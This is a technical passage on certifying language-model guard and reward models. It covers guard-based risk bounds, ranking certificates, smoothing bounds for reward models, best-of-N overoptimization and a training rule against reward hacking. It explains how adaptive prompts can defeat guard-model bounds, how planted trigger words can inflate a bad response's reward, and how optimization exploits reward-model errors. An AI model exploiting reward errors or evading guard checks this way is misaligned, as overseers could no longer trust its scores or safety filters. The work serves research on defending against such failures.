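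A statistical guarantee can avoid measuring distance. It bounds how often a system fails on inputs like those in a test sample, which may include paraphrases, negations and anything else users write. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this idea to a language model that writes its answer one claim at a time. A guard model checks the text after each claim, and the system goes back and tries again if the risk looks too high.

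The risk of an answer is one minus the guard model's probability that the answer is safe. Kang and colleagues average this risk over a calibration sample and use standard inequalities to bound the true average. If 500 answers have an average risk of 0.05, for example, the bound at 95% confidence is just under 0.08. The same approach can select settings that keep the average below a target. All the settings they tested stayed below a target of 0.10.

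The theorem as printed appears to guarantee that an answer's risk is below the bound with high probability, but the proof covers only the average risk. Suppose one answer in ten has a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. A large sample would give a bound just above 0.10 at 99% confidence, yet only 90% of answers would have a risk below that bound.

Someone can deliberately choose prompts on which the system fails, so a low average offers little protection. The tests included prompts with attack suffixes, but the search had optimized them against the language model, not the guard model or the whole system. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar prompts and new attack strategies could make the system less safe than the bound suggests.

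The guarantee also depends on the guard model's scores reflecting what the answers mean. If a reworded answer is harmful but the guard model scores it as safe, the measured risk is too low. Using human judgments of harm for the calibration sample would fix this, because the same inequalities hold for any risk between 0 and 1. The bound would then apply to actual harm, but still only on average and for prompts like those in the sample.

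## What a guarantee for a reward model would have to cover

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for a reward model over token edits. Almost all text certificates cover classifiers, which compare one score with a threshold, but a guarantee for a reward model has to show that two or more scores stay in the same order. The closest published guarantee is for search engines, which also rank texts by score.

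### A certificate for search rankings

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, consider website owners who replace words with synonyms to move a page up the results. Their method, CertDR, applies SAFER's random synonyms to a ranker whose scores run from 0 to 1. If synonym swaps can raise the average score of a page $d$ by at most $o_d$, no page outside the top $K$ can enter it as long as

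$$\bar f(d_K) - \bar f(d_{K+1}) > \max_d o_d,$$

where $\bar f$ is the averaged score and $d_K$ is the page in place $K$.

Few rankings met this condition. With BERT as the ranker, CertDR certified the top result for 15.5% of 200 queries over web documents, the top ten for 3% and the top twenty for none. One reason is that 1,000 copies left a sampling error of 0.086, which the gap also had to cover. Smoothing also made the search results worse. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a relevant page always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.44 to 0.36, or to 0.23 when the ranker hadn't trained on altered documents.

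A reward model would need a stronger guarantee than CertDR provides. CertDR covers only swaps between listed synonyms, and it assumes that nobody edits the top $K$ pages, so only the scores of lower-ranked pages can change.

### What smoothing would guarantee

Suppose a reward model's scores run from 0 to 1, and the system averages them over copies of the response in which a mask hides each token with probability $\beta$. The masking argument that Chen and colleagues use for classifiers carries over, because no two rewards can differ by more than 1. If $d$ substitutions turn response $y$ into $y'$, the smoothed reward $g$ satisfies

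$$|g(x,y') - g(x,y)| \leq 1 - \beta^d.$$

Edits can lower the better response's score and raise the worse one's. Response A is sure to stay ahead of response B after $d$ substitutions in each only if

$$g(x,A) - g(x,B) > 2(1 - \beta^d).$$

If only B changes, half this gap is enough. If the system also masks the prompt, $k$ substitutions in the prompt count as $k$ more substitutions in each response, so the exponent becomes $d + k$.

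The table shows the gap that A's lead must exceed. No gap can be larger than 1.

| Tokens masked | One edit to each | Three edits to each | Five edits to each | Most edits to each that any gap can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | impossible | impossible | 0 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.98 | impossible | 3 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 6 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 13 |

The last column matches the ceilings for a masked classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

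These conditions use only the two averages. For image classifiers, *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) got stronger guarantees by also using the distribution of confidence scores across noisy copies. Using the distribution of scores would help here too. If every copy of A scores exactly $a$ and every copy of B scores exactly $b$, then after $d$ edits A's average is at least $\beta^d a$ and B's is at most $\beta^d b + 1 - \beta^d$. At 90% masking, the required gap falls from 0.20 to 0.11 for one edit and from 0.82 to 0.69 for five. Real scores vary from copy to copy, so the reduction would be smaller.

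As with classifiers, there are some decisions that no method can certify. If A and B differ at $2d$ positions or fewer, $d$ substitutions in each can make them identical, and their scores must then be equal.

### How much quality shows in a tenth of the text

With 90% of tokens masked at random, a 300-token answer has about 30 visible tokens. These may be enough to show its subject and tone, but if checking a calculation requires three particular tokens, only one masked copy in 1,000 shows all three.

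Masking also shrinks the score gaps that the guarantee needs. By the same argument as before, the smoothed scores of two responses of equal length that differ at $h$ positions can be at most $1 - \beta^h$ apart, so one wrong digit can lower the score by at most 0.1. For the guarantee to cover five edits to each response, the two must differ at 17 or more positions. Even then, the reward model would have to give nearly the highest possible score to one and nearly the lowest to the other whenever masking leaves a difference visible.

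Nobody seems to have measured how well a reward model ranks responses with 90% of their tokens hidden. The smoothed spam classifier did well with a tenth of the words, but spam has many telltale words, whereas a reward model often compares two fluent answers to the same question. Training on masked responses would probably help, as training on altered documents helped CertDR. A smoothed reward model might then separate a refusal from a harmful answer, or an answer from an irrelevant text, but it seems much less likely to detect a subtle error in reasoning.

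Sampling error raises the requirement further. With 1,000 copies of each response, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, limits the error in each average to about 0.05 at 99% confidence overall. The measured gap would then have to exceed 0.30 to cover one edit to each response.

### Rewards need limits before averaging

The proof requires rewards to have a fixed range, which raw rewards lack. If a single new token raised the reward by 1,000 whenever it was visible, the average would still rise by 100 under 90% masking. The system must therefore limit each copy's reward to a fixed range before averaging.

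The required gap is proportional to the width of the permitted reward range. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish with average rewards of up to 43.78, so a range that kept all such scores distinct might run from −20 to 45. Covering one edit to each response at 90% masking would then require a raw gap of 13. Clipping rewards to a range 10 points wide would reduce this to 2, but any copies with rewards above the upper limit would get the same score.

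A sigmoid limits rewards more gradually. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the new response beats the reference. If two responses score 1 above and 1 below the reference, their shaped rewards are 0.73 and 0.27. If masking left that gap of 0.46 intact, it would cover two edits to each at 90% masking. If they score 4 and 2 above it, the shaped rewards are 0.98 and 0.88, and the gap doesn't cover even one edit to each. The raw difference is 2 in both cases. The guarantee is therefore weakest among good responses, which are the ones that best-of-N selection and the later stages of training have to compare.

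Limiting rewards with a sigmoid helped in Fu and colleagues' experiments, even without a certificate. They trained a language model with 2 billion parameters by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and had another model compare its answers with those it gave before this training. Its win rate, adjusted for length, was 0.1% after training on raw rewards and 70.8% with the sigmoid. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, perhaps because the limits rose along with the rewards. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which doesn't train a separate network to predict rewards, so much of its benefit with PPO probably came from making that network's task easier.

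Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, show how to do without limits for models that predict a number from an image. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives predictions with variance $C$, the average moves by less than $\epsilon$ within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{C}\right)}.$$

This works because Gaussian noise can produce any noisy image from either of two originals. A masked copy that shows a newly substituted token can't come from the original text, so the variance for the original doesn't depend on that copy's reward. Random substitution can produce such a copy from the original, but rarely. With 90% noise and a vocabulary of 50,000, the same argument only limits the change in the average from one edit to about 24 standard deviations, which is far too loose to be useful.

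### Optimization goes beyond the radius

Best-of-N selection draws N complete responses, which may differ at hundreds of positions rather than a few. At 90% masking, the smoothing bound allows a change of 0.99 after 44 substitutions, so it puts almost no limit on how much the scores of two such responses can differ. A reward model could be stable under small edits to every response and still overrate a whole style of answer.

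What matters for selection is how good the highest-scoring responses really are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank all possible responses to a prompt by reward and write $Q(u)$ for the average true quality at rank $u$, from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. The expected quality of the selected response is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

At N = 64, the selected response has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1%. A flaw confined to that 1% would barely affect a reward model's average accuracy, but could spoil nearly half the selections.

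Whether more samples eventually do harm depends on how often very large errors occur. Gui and colleagues analyse picking the highest-scoring of N responses when the reward equals true quality plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, the selected response keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, where large values are more common, the improvement levels off. When very large errors are even more common, as with Student's t distribution, the highest scores eventually come almost entirely from errors, and the selected response is no better than a random one. If errors vary most for bad responses, the selected response can end up worse than a random one even with normally distributed errors.

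*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the decline begins when answers are either correct or wrong. Suppose both groups' rewards are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

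$$n^\star = e^{t^2/2}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}.$$

With means 1.0 apart, this is about 259 samples if the standard deviations differ by 0.3, but only 7 if they differ by 0.5. Smoothing might change the standard deviations, but the formula does not include a certified radius.

Quality doesn't always decline as N, the number of responses sampled per prompt, grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is always too high by the same amount picks the same responses as the true reward. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. But 32 responses can't reveal much about rarer flaws, because by their bound a flaw in the top 0.1% of responses changes the result by at most 3.2% of the quality scale at N = 32. In a separate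 test with 256 answers per problem, one reward model scored mathematics answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 256.

Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes which responses the language model tends to write. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between measured and true reward grows with the strength of optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of preference data. They measure how far a trained model departs from its starting point by the KL divergence $K$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $M$ comparisons in the training data, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

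$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller models on up to 300,000 of its preferences. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. Even when the amount of data is the limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain predicted by the formula by only about 11%.

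Developers commonly penalize KL divergence to limit how much training changes a model, but a small divergence doesn't mean few edits. Selecting the best of 64 responses gives a divergence of at most 3.2, by a standard formula, even if the selected response shares hardly any tokens with a typical one. A KL penalty therefore doesn't ensure that responses stay within a certified radius, which is measured in edits. Resistance to edits may still help, since judges preferred the language models that Tamber and colleagues trained with their more robust reward models.

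### Certifying the direction of an update

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do certify something about a reward model, but they vary its parameters instead of the text. Their method applies to algorithms that sample a group of $K$ responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

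$$A_j = r(x,y_j) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_k).$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, the update pushes in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues therefore ask how far the parameters $\theta$ could shift before the sign flips:

$$\Delta_j = \sup\big\{\tau \geq 0 : \mathrm{sign}\,A_j(\theta') = \mathrm{sign}\,A_j(\theta) \text{ whenever } \|\theta' - \theta\| \leq \tau\big\}.$$

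Computing this for all parameters would take too much memory, so they vary only the readout weights $w$, which turn the final internal vector $h_j$ into a reward. If the weights shift by $\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. The most damaging shift points directly along $h_j - \bar h$, which gives

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

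The radius is small if the advantage is small or if the response's internal vector is unusual for its group. The training rule, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with its worst value for any shift of length up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\right) A_j.$$

Suppose two responses both lie at distance 4 from the average vector, with advantages of 1.0 and 0.2. Their radii are 0.25 and 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first advantage falls to 0.6 and the second to −0.2, so training makes the second response less likely instead of more likely. Such reversals are common because the rule sets $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen share of each batch, 40% in one experiment, has a radius below $\varepsilon$.

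Ono and colleagues used a separate reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The table shows the percentage of times the judge preferred the trained model's response to a human-written one.

| Task and model (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia (1 billion) | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
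| Summaries, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia (2.8 billion) | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took about as long per step as ordinary training. Some of its leads are small, and several of the competing results come from a single run. The researchers also used the judge's verdicts to choose each method's settings, so all the methods' scores may be somewhat inflated. For the smallest model, the reward model's accuracy on the responses in training fell toward 50% under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. With a very weak KL penalty, both methods collapsed.

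The certificate is exact only for changes to the readout weights. Ono and colleagues prove that, in a linear approximation, the radius for changes to all parameters can only be smaller. In tests, responses with a larger $\Delta_j$ tended to keep their signs when random noise changed the whole model (rank correlation 0.72) or the input embeddings (0.67). The input-embedding test comes closest to an edit of the text, but it used random noise, so it doesn't guarantee anything about token substitutions.

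A large $\Delta_j$ can't rule out a planted trigger. If one word greatly raises a bad response's reward, the advantage may be large compared with the distance $\|h_j - \bar h\|$, in which case the response keeps nearly its full weight. The rule can also make training more sensitive to small edits. In the example above, an edit that changed an advantage from 0.01 to −0.01 but barely moved the internal vectors would change the adjusted advantage from −0.39 to +0.39.

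Smoothing could give the corresponding guarantee over text. If every response in the group may have up to $d$ substitutions, the sign of a response's advantage cannot change when its smoothed reward differs from the average of the others by more than $2(1 - \beta^d)$. At 90% masking with one substitution per response, this threshold is again 0.2, and responses from the same model to the same prompt may often score closer together than that.
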